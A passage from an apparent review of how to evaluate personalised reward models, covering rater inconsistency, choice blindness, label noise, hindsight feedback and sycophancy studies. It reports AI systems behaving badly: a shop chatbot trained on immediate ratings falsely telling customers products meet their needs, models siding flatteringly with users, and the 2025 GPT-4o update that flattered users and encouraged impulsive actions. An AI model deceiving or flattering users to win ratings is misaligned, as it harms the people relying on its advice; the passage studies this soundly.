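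When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match about two times in three, an average margin of 33 percentage points. The tests did not specify which should come first, so neither answer was strictly wrong. The preference for style remained when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the longer list of values did not cause it. Without any profile, most of the models favoured secular views and long, formal replies, so a religious user who likes short, warm messages would start at a disadvantage.

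Ghate and colleagues invented their users' preferences, so they know exactly when a model has failed to follow one. But invented preferences cannot show whether real people would be satisfied, since a real person may apply a value inconsistently or care about it only in certain situations. The benchmark is therefore better suited to finding faults in a reward model than to certifying that it works.

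Developers could use the swapping method on Ana's model without inventing a user. They could write pairs of letters in which the more careful draft is less formal, score both drafts with the model, and ask Ana which she would send. If she consistently picked the careful draft and the model scored the more formal one higher, they would have found an error that might never show up in her ordinary log.

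## Users' own judgements and how far they repeat

Asking a user which of two replies she prefers is more direct than asking a stranger, but her answer is of little use if she would choose differently next week. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies of personalised replies that checked whether users' judgements repeat. People judged replies to their own questions, and some of them judged the same replies again three days later.

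### Replies to users' own questions

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to extract a profile and a list of recent questions, then added things that had happened to them in the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine of these "memories" and had a chatbot write two replies, one with the memories and one without. They picked the chatbot at random from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Participants said which reply they would rather receive and whether it was much or slightly better, or said that the two were about the same. Removing failed attention checks and other abnormal responses left 821 judgements from 87 people.

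The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the chatbot to use the memories.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

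Under the ordinary instructions, participants preferred replies without memory by 3 points, which could easily be chance, since even all 821 judgements together would leave a margin of error of about 6 points. With the same instructions, they preferred replies with memory by 44% to 35% when GPT-5.2 wrote them and by 48% to 37% when Claude did, but preferred replies without it by 60% to 31% when Gemini did. These results don't show how much memory helps with a typical question, because a language model had first selected the 15 questions per person on which memories changed the reply most.

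The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the choices. A language model read some of the judged pairs and proposed criteria that might explain the choices. In one run this produced 12 features, such as the difference in length and whether a reply assumed too much about the user. Logistic regression set the weights, which are the same for everyone, so the score depends on the user only through her memories and not through her own earlier choices.

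The model was tested on people it had not been trained on, using the 291 pairs in which the participant had called one reply "much better".

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, given the memories | 52.9% |
| Always pick the reply without memory | 55.0% |
| AI judge (GPT-5.2) | 58.1% |
| Pretrained reward model, without the memories | 58.8% |
| AI judge with written criteria | 59.6% |
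| Trained model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Trained model, other features only | 67.0% |
| Trained model, all features | 72.8% |

The trained model did best, but its advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. The paper's counts for each chatbot imply that we could have scored 64% with a crude rule of picking the reply without memory if Gemini wrote it and the reply with memory otherwise, though we could only choose this rule with hindsight. The model gave the most weight to the number of headings and the length of the reply. But adding memory features raised the score by 6 points over the other features alone, so the model seems to have learned something about when people want an assistant to use what it knows about them.

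The AI judge and the pretrained reward model chose the reply with memory too often. Participants preferred it in 45% of these pairs, while the AI judge picked it in 67% and the pretrained reward model in 81%. When the researchers withheld the memories from the pretrained model, it picked that reply only 20% of the time. A developer who relied on either evaluator would have concluded that memory was a clear improvement.

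Participants judged the replies as soon as they had read them. One participant compared two replies to a question from their own chat history, about when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon, and found the reply without memory much better. But the deadline had probably passed by then, and the participant never tried either plan.

### What a 68% repeat rate implies

Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them, or 68%.

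This puts a ceiling on held-out accuracy, because even a model that knew exactly what Ana preferred could not predict her slips. The height of the ceiling depends on why people change their answers. Suppose Ana has a real preference on every pair, but each time she answers there is a probability e that she goes against it. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, so e = 0.2

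A perfect model of her preferences would then match 80% of her recorded answers.

Alternatively, Ana may have no preference on some pairs, and answer those at random, but answer the rest with complete consistency. She would repeat her answer on half of the random pairs, so a 68% repeat rate means that she answers 64% of the pairs at random. A perfect model would predict all her answers on the other 36% and half of her random answers, for an accuracy of 68%.

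Any mixture of slips and indecision gives a ceiling between 68% and 80%, provided that her second answer doesn't depend on her first. Asking a third time would not narrow this range, because she would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs whether the cause was entirely slips or entirely indecision. A fourth round would help, because her answers would split two against two on 15% of pairs if the cause was slips and on 24% if it was indecision.

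How good the reward model's 72.8% accuracy is depends on the ceiling set by users' inconsistency. The model was tested only on "much better" pairs, where users repeated their choice 73.9% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) on "slightly better" pairs. The researchers describe the model as approaching the 73.9%, but that is the ceiling only if users choose at random on some pairs and never slip on the others. If they slip equally often on all pairs, the ceiling is 85%. The model may therefore have identified users' preferences on 98% of the pairs where they had one, under the first assumption, or on 83% of all pairs, under the second.

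Seventy-five comparisons are also very few. The 95% interval for the overall repeat rate is about 57% to 77%, which allows ceilings from 57% to 87%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Some of them may have remembered their first answers, which would make the repeat rate too high. Others may really have changed their minds in three days. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" presumably counted as a change, although it is much smaller than a reversal.

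Studies with several judges for each item usually calculate a different ceiling, based on how far people agree with one another. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared each pair of AI-generated designs, and on average a designer sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.24 for one person's rating of a written reply and 0.74 for the average rating of about nine people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such figures could be low even if every judge were perfectly consistent, so they can't replace a repeat test for Ana. The near-perfect accuracy that Ma and colleagues obtained with written rubrics can't replace one either, because it includes none of the users' own inconsistency.

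### The magic barrier

Researchers on recommender systems met this problem decades ago. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early system that used like-minded people as "filters and guides", and reports one of the first re-rating studies. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) examines the noise in users' ratings in more depth.

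This limit on accuracy is called the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users of a commercial film site, defines it as the lowest error we can expect from any recommendation algorithm. Suppose Ana gives the same article three stars half the time she rates it and five stars the other half. The best possible prediction is four stars, which is wrong by one star every time, so no recommender can have a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) below one star on her ratings of that article.

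In practice, recommenders become hard to compare before their error falls to the barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) used five re-ratings and treated the barrier as uncertain, since a limited number of re-ratings can only estimate it. Even when a recommender's error is above the best estimate of the barrier, there may already be a substantial chance that noise in the ratings explains the result. The paper suggests checking whether the 99% confidence intervals for the error and the barrier overlap.

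*Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) compared an ideal recommender, which always predicted the average of a user's repeated ratings, with a copy that had more and more noise added to its predictions. Up to a certain amount of noise, the difference between their error scores was not significant at the usual 5% level. Once a recommender reaches a certain quality, developers may therefore keep trying to improve it with no evidence that it is getting better.

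Asking users to repeat their judgements can raise the ceiling, which more feedback of the same kind won't do. *Rate It Again*, a 2009 paper by Amatriain, Pujol, Tintarev and Oliver, proposed using re-ratings to remove some of the noise before training. If Ana slips 20% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time. This takes three times as many answers and doesn't help with pairs on which she has no preference. Repeating questions would still be worth considering for a new user, because a personalised model has so little data to average out errors. At Ana's 20% rate, there is a 49% chance that at least one of her first three comparisons is wrong.

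### Different scores for the same reply

PRISM, a dataset used for personalised reward models, contains some accidental repeats, in which the same person scored near-identical exchanges more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

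Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no opinion to report, and 14 as preferences that the person had constructed on the spot. The greeting is a convincing example of a non-attitude, since it is hard to imagine a strong preference about it. But the 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the share classed as non-attitudes (57%) can't be applied to PRISM ratings as a whole.

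Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs. This is much higher than the 20% for all similar pairs together, so people who rated many such pairs must have been far more consistent than people who rated few. The 20% seems the better guide to how common inconsistent scores are in the data, and the 56% may not be very informative about people who rated only one or two similar pairs.

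### Choice blindness

Experiments on choice blindness test whether people notice when researchers secretly swap what they have chosen. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and then had to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with chatbot replies. Fifty Prolific participants each judged 20 pairs. After four of these judgements, they saw the reply they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to explain their choice. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%).

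In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw a reply that claimed Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised the second reply as "specific and accurate".

Wu concludes that the preferences used in RLHF depend heavily on how researchers elicit them. An obvious objection is that the participants may not have been paying attention, or may have trusted the page. They saw one reply, with no reminder of the other, and had no reason to suspect a trick. Anyone who felt that something was wrong might have assumed they had misclicked.

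The explanations support this objection considerably. In 69 trials (34.5%), the explanation matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, although they were looking at the other one. Together with the 18 trials in which participants objected, 44% of trials contained some trace of the original choice. Another 71 explanations were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Only 42 (21%) described the swapped text. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people apparently noticed but said nothing at the time.

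The experiment also didn't test whether participants would repeat their choices, because the swap came after they had chosen and nobody asked them to choose again. They might have picked the same reply every time and still missed the swap. The replies may also have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing verdicts only 56% of the time. Ana would probably be more likely to notice a swap in a letter to her own landlord.

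But inattention doesn't explain everything. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices changed what they chose later, which would be surprising if they had ignored the swap. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the inconsistencies in their data persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently.

I would take the experiment mainly as evidence about explanations and confirmations.

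A user who is told "You prefer formal letters" and asked whether this is right might well agree, but she might agree just as readily if told that she prefers chatty ones. Developers should therefore give little weight to a user's confirmation of her profile, and more to whether she makes the same choice again without being reminded of her earlier one.

Language models are not reliably better than people at noticing when their choices are misreported. Wu had 15 models judge pairs of replies, then calmly told each one that it had picked the reply it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false account. But when Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, four of the 15 accepted the false account much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

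### What unreliable answers do to a reward model

Wu also measured the effect of wrong answers in the training data. The experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons. Wu reversed the recorded choice in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, trained reward models on the result, and tested the models on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

For DeBERTa, a small model, the average margin by which the chosen reply outscored the rejected one halved when about 16% of the training choices were wrong, compared with about 33% for Gemma, a larger model. Accuracy barely changed, with DeBERTa's falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of choices were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the training data contained no information about which reply people had preferred.

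The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this pattern. If one draft leads another by 2 points, Ana picks it 88% of the time. If the log then records 20% of her picks wrongly, the draft appears to win only 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 point, so the better draft is still ahead. Random errors therefore make a model less confident before they make it rank replies wrongly, at least when it has plenty of data.

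To test whether the damage affected which replies a model selects, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had the corrupted reward models pick the best. A reward model trained on the original data then scored the selections. With clean training data, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank to about zero as the share of reversed choices rose to 50%, where it had to disappear because reversing half the choices makes them random. Every corrupted model, even the one trained on random choices, scored its own selections higher as the number of candidates grew, because it was judging replies it had picked for their high scores. Self-judged win rates are so high for the same reason. Since the final scores came from a reward model rather than from people, the experiment doesn't show how much people would have minded the worse selections.

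Errors did more harm when they fell on close pairs. Reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left most of it intact. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found in its repeat test that people change their minds more often about close pairs. But Wu reversed every choice in the group, which trains the model on the opposite preference. Real indecision should do less damage, because an undecided person would pick each reply about half the time.

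### When Ana is consistently wrong

Some researchers use repeat tests to decide whose answers to trust. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some items twice and monitoring the quality of their work by how well their answers agree. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative, repeats 20 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to participants whose answers are more stable.

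Removing inconsistent annotators is a sensible way to catch careless answers, but it can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, developers can't use this filter for Ana's personalised model, because a more consistent person's ratings wouldn't show what she thinks.

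*Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* argues that research on noisy ratings concentrates on accuracy, when a recommender should aim for a good personalised experience. These aims can conflict. Suppose article B would satisfy Ana more than article A by 1 point, but A's alarming headline adds 4 points to its appeal. A then leads by 3 points, so she picks it 95% of the time and gives the same answer twice 91% of the time. If the assistant could remove the headline's effect, she would pick B 73% of the time and give the same answer twice only 61% of the time. Her answers would be less reliable but better evidence of what satisfies her, so a scheme that rewards consistency would favour the answers influenced by the headline.

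## Later ratings, surveys and live experiments

Asking Ana the same question again after she knows how her choice turned out is a better check than repeating it before then, which can't reveal a mistake she makes both times. Few studies of AI replies do this, but one experiment with a shopping chatbot comes close, and its results give strong reason to distrust the ratings people give at the end of a conversation.

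### A shopping chatbot rated twice

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study advice whose value depends on what happens after the user acts on it. In their main setting, a customer visits an online shop that offers three products, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot knows each product's price and eight other features, but the customer can learn about the features only by asking. Two further settings replace the products with restaurants and online courses.

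The customer's "true utility" follows a fixed rule:

- It is 0 if she buys nothing.
- It is −1 if she buys a product that fails her requirement.
- Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price she paid.

Suppose two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, buying the more expensive one gives 0.77, and buying the third television gives −1.

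Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback from a language model playing a customer. The simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and then picked the shop with the better service. For immediate feedback, it picked a shop straight after deciding what to buy. For hindsight simulation, it was first told how the purchase would have turned out. "Partial" hindsight revealed only whether the chosen product met the requirement, while "oracle" hindsight revealed everything.

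The table shows results for one small chatbot, Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO. Simulated customers gave the ratings, which run from −1 to 1.

| Training feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings and a utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. On average, they would have been better off buying nothing.

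### Why ratings rose while utility fell

An immediate rating reflects only what the customer expects, as Ana's thumbs-up for the letter to her landlord did. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value, which is the customer's average utility across the outcomes she believes possible after the conversation. False claims are an easy way for the chatbot to raise the rating, because they change what she believes about the television without changing the television itself.

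In one of their examples, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. After the honest answer the customer leaves with nothing, for a utility of 0, whereas the false answer pleases her but leads to a utility of −1. Training on immediate ratings therefore reinforces the false answer, even if nobody intends to deceive her.

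With hindsight, the feedback depends on a world model's predictions of what would happen after the purchase. The world model isn't given the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot cannot improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on those claims. In the table, replacing a large world model with the chatbot's own smaller one lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12.

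The training also had effects outside the shop. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama 3 8B had an average accuracy of 44% before this training. Its accuracy was 43% after training on immediate shop ratings and 50% after training with hindsight. This supports the explanation, because a chatbot that had learned to be honest about televisions should also be more truthful about other things.

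Liang and colleagues also work out how much error remains if the user waits for N periods before judging. Suppose each period's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. When we compare two chatbots after N periods, the difference we see is within this distance of the true difference:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one period. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 without waiting, 1.1 after 20 periods and 0.05 after 50. How long Ana should wait depends on the decision. Three weeks may be enough for a letter to her landlord, but her pension article could affect her finances for decades. The result also assumes that she correctly judges what has happened, apart from random slips.

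### What people said before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 Prolific participants. Each participant received a shopping task with a set requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. The chatbots had generated their answers beforehand. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

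| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared only the chatbots' immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. Those ratings differed by 0.05 points, about a third of the standard error of the difference. The hindsight ratings differed by 1.06 points, more than five times the standard error of that difference.

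Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). If these tests used each group's 100 participants, the correlations were about 0.34 and 0.07. So immediate ratings contained some information about utility until developers trained a chatbot to maximise them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Ana's thumbs-ups could likewise become less valid once her assistant starts learning from them, even if she rates drafts exactly as before.

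The hindsight ratings are further from satisfaction than they might seem. Participants didn't need a television, and the researchers chose the requirement it had to meet. Participants then learned only whether the product met that requirement, so they would naturally have lowered their rating when they found out that the chatbot had misled them. For Ana, whose own standard is partly unknown, a second rating would come closer to her judgement on reflection, but nobody could check it against a rule.

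Hindsight also leaves out the options the user didn't take. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot could wrongly tell them that no product was suitable without lowering its second rating. Liang and colleagues show a related failure with dishwashers. Two models had the adjustable racks the customer required, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. Their rule gives this purchase a utility of 0.81. The customer would have been satisfied with the racks and never known that a suitable model cost $180 less.

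Real outcomes also depend partly on luck. If a firm letter to a landlord works 60% of the time and a friendly one 50%, the firm letter is only 1.2 times as likely to work. Ana may still give it five stars because it worked. Waiting for the outcome before she rates the letter removes the error from her expectations but adds error from luck, which averages out only over many letters.

### Flattering replies

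Judging the chatbot in hindsight works in the shop because the customer eventually finds out that it was wrong, but people who ask for advice about a quarrel may never find out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a chatbot tells such people they were right.

The study first measured how common such replies are, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of the writers to be in the wrong. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

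Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o, was instructed to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

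The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the ratings for the third experiment and one of the other two. The table shows how the approving chatbot's results differed from the disapproving one's.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
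| Trust in its morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants gave better ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also said they were more likely to come back to it, which is a problem for methods that treat return visits as a sign of lasting satisfaction. Both groups were equally likely to describe the replies as "objective" or "fair", so participants apparently didn't recognise the flattery.

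The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery, though. The other chatbot was instructed to treat users as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy hearing about a real conflict. We can't infer from a 9% difference between approval and condemnation how users would have rated a balanced reply.

The experiments also provide less clear evidence about harm than about ratings. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had at least judged the writer to be wrong, but participants in the live chats described ambiguous disputes, and some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions at the end of the session and didn't follow up to see who apologised or how the relationships fared.

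This suggests that a later rating from Ana may fail in a different way from an immediate one. Suppose her assistant tells her she was right in a quarrel with her sister, and she doesn't call her sister. If the assistant asks a month later whether its advice was good, she may say yes because the advice convinced her that her sister was to blame. She has had time to reflect, but the assistant has influenced her reflection. She also never sees what would have happened if she had called, so the advice is a credence good, meaning that she can't judge its quality even after taking it.

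Developers can check for flattery without waiting for an outcome. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot's reply with new replies generated after removing the user's stated opinion from the prompt. If the substance changes, the chatbot was responding to the opinion. The paper also cites evidence that giving a model more information can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the real outcome. Whether a draft agrees with Ana could be such information, because it would help the model predict her thumbs-up but might make it worse at predicting how well the draft serves her.

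### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem arose in a deployed system on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

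The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* summarises OpenAI's explanation of the failure. The company had used a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal and undermined existing safeguards against sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effect stronger. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its usual evaluations and small user tests did not reveal the problem.

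*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style. It had also run A/B tests, live experiments in which different users get different versions, and it went ahead with the release because the results were positive.

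The A/B tests may have worked as intended and correctly shown that users liked the new version in the moment. But they couldn't provide independent evidence about satisfaction if they relied on the same kind of reaction that had shaped the model. Random assignment ensures that the new version caused the difference in users' reactions, but it doesn't make those reactions a better measure of how well the replies served them.

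The complaints after the release are also biased, because people who were happy with the flattery had no reason to complain, so we can't conclude that most users were dissatisfied. OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged the behaviour unacceptable, and that judgement depended partly on a view of what a chatbot should do for people.

A similar fault in personalised reward models could be harder to detect. With the April update, users saw the same change at once and could compare examples. OpenAI observed in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default could not suit all 500 million weekly users. Personalisation is an obvious response, but if each person's model learned to flatter them about different things, users might have no common pattern to report, and someone like Ana might mistake the flattery for understanding.

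### Surveys and the answers that are missing

User surveys have a longer history in recommender systems. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys in which people rate their experience with items they have already consumed. These ratings contain information that clicks and other engagement data lack, and the researchers treat them as a proxy for underlying satisfaction.

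Users answer satisfaction surveys for only a "tiny fraction" of interactions. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore train an imputation network to predict how satisfied users would have said they were with everything else they consumed. A second network, trained alongside the first, decides what to recommend, and its reward includes the predicted satisfaction. The researchers report that the approach showed promise in offline analysis and in live experiments on a large commercial platform.

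A survey answer is better evidence of satisfaction than a click because the user has already experienced the item. If the survey arrives soon afterwards, it measures something between her liking in the moment and her judgement on reflection. For Ana's pension article, the survey would probably arrive before her evening verdict, and certainly before she moved her savings.

The missing answers are a more serious difficulty, because survey answers, like ratings, may not be missing at random. Suppose users watch 10,000 videos and 60% of the viewings satisfy them. If they answer a survey after 2% of the satisfying viewings and 1% of the others, they give 120 positive answers and 40 negative ones, so the survey shows 75% satisfaction. An imputation model trained on these answers would make the same error, and testing it on held-out answers would not reveal it, because those answers come from the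 same people.

This bias can reverse the result of a live experiment. Suppose a new system satisfies users in only 50% of viewings and annoys them so much in the rest that they answer half as often as before. The survey now collects 100 positive answers and 25 negative ones, so reported satisfaction rises to 80%. Randomly assigning users to the two systems doesn't remove the bias, because the systems affect who answers.

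The platform could instead pay a random sample of users to answer. With the original 160 answers, the true share of satisfying viewings could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.6%, depending on what everyone else would have said. If payment produced answers for 8,000 of the viewings and 62% were positive, the true share would be between about 50% and 70%. The platform could then compare the imputation model's predictions with the answers of people who would normally have ignored the survey. Payment may attract careless answers, but the platform could ask some questions twice, as in the repeat tests, to find out how common they were.

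The imputation model also needs testing on the videos that the recommender chooses because of its predictions, since this selection will favour videos whose scores are too high. The same effect inflates self-judged win rates. New surveys about the selected videos would show how much too high the predictions were, at least among the people who answered.

### Twitter users' stated preferences

A survey can also show whether a system that people use more gives them what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. (Milli also led the earlier study that used Twitter's "See less often" button as an anchor.)

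A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because each participant judged both sets, differences in whom people followed could not explain the result.

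Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24). Participants felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

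Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list. Use can therefore rise a lot while stated preference hardly rises, and for political tweets the two measures moved in opposite directions. But the differences in stated preference are small, so the study is better evidence that people's engagement is a poor guide to what they prefer than that the algorithm made them much worse off.

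Milli and colleagues also ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and took the top ten. This list contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the participant's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

The stated preferences probably reflect people's considered standards better than lingering on a tweet does. But participants judged the tweets on first reading, and may have answered as they thought a reasonable person should. They may also have sincerely preferred not to hear from opponents. Whether the new list would have satisfied them therefore depends on their own standards. Someone who uses Twitter to understand the other side might say no to each unwelcome tweet but still regret losing them all.

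The sample also limits what we can conclude about other users. Participants had to install the extension, and 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Rating about 20 tweets in a row may have tired them. Each visit gave only a snapshot, but the algorithm had probably already influenced which accounts people followed, so the chronological list did not show what they would have chosen without it.

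### What the live test of MTRec measured

Inferring satisfaction from behaviour would avoid the need for surveys. *MTRec* infers a "mental reward" this way, but acknowledges that evaluating the inferred rewards directly is "almost impossible" because no data record the true ones. It offers two indirect checks instead.

First, the average inferred reward fell over the first ten steps of users' histories in a dataset of Amazon book reviews. The researchers think users were getting tired. This is plausible, but people might also buy the books they want most first, or the method might produce the decline regardless of how users felt.

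The second check covers the actions users took. The researchers expected these to have high inferred rewards, but a noticeable share had low ones. They interpret these cases as people acting against their real preferences, and so as support for the model. However, a model that was wrong about those users would produce the same pattern. High rewards for nearly all the actions would have matched the original expectation, so it is hard to see which result would have counted against the model.

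A small survey would be a much better test. The platform could ask users about clicks with high and low inferred rewards, without telling them which were which. If the model detects dissatisfaction, users should report regret more often after clicks with low inferred rewards. A few hundred answers might be enough, because the survey would only have to test the model.

The other experiments measured behaviour. On the Amazon data, MTRec improved predictions of users' recorded actions and scored higher on a measure that favours long sequences of activity. In a simulated shop, it raised one recommender's click rate from 54% to 68% and another's from 71% to 91%. The live test on the short-video platform compared it with a model trained on clicks, and the only result reported was the 7% increase in viewing time.

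The researchers reason that more satisfied users would engage more, so the increase shows better recommendations. This doesn't follow in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. When sessions of 2 items with a utility of 4 become 7% longer, their utility rises to 4.28 if the user's interest lasts longer, but falls to 3.86 if the videos are harder to stop watching.

### Testing one person's model

None of these studies used later ratings to compare a personalised reward model with a global one. Liang and colleagues list personalised hindsight as future work, since people can value the same outcome differently. An average over 200 shoppers can show that one way of training a chatbot is better than another, but it doesn't show Ana's developers whether her model serves her.

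They could run an experiment on Ana alone, if she agreed. Each time she needed a letter, the assistant would choose at random between a draft selected by her personalised model and one selected by the global model. A few weeks later, it would ask her how well the letter had served her, without revealing which model had selected it. The choice should be random because she might otherwise use the personalised model mainly for easy letters, which tend to turn out well anyway.

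The number of letters needed depends on the size of the difference between the models. If Ana's later ratings of the two models differed as much as the hindsight ratings in the shopping study, and varied as much, about 25 letters from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they differed by only 0.2 points on the five-point scale, it would take about 700 letters from each. At one letter a day, that would last almost four years, and her preferences might well change before the experiment ended. Ana would also have to answer nearly every request for a rating, including those about letters that went badly and that she would rather forget.

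## Simulated users and AI judges

An experiment on Ana alone could last for years, but a program that stands in for her can compare thousands of letters in an afternoon. The researchers who write the program choose its preferences, so they know them exactly and can check a reward model's scores against them instead of against a log of choices. Some simulated users are formulas that score replies, and others are language models instructed to judge as a particular person would.

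### Building users from reward models

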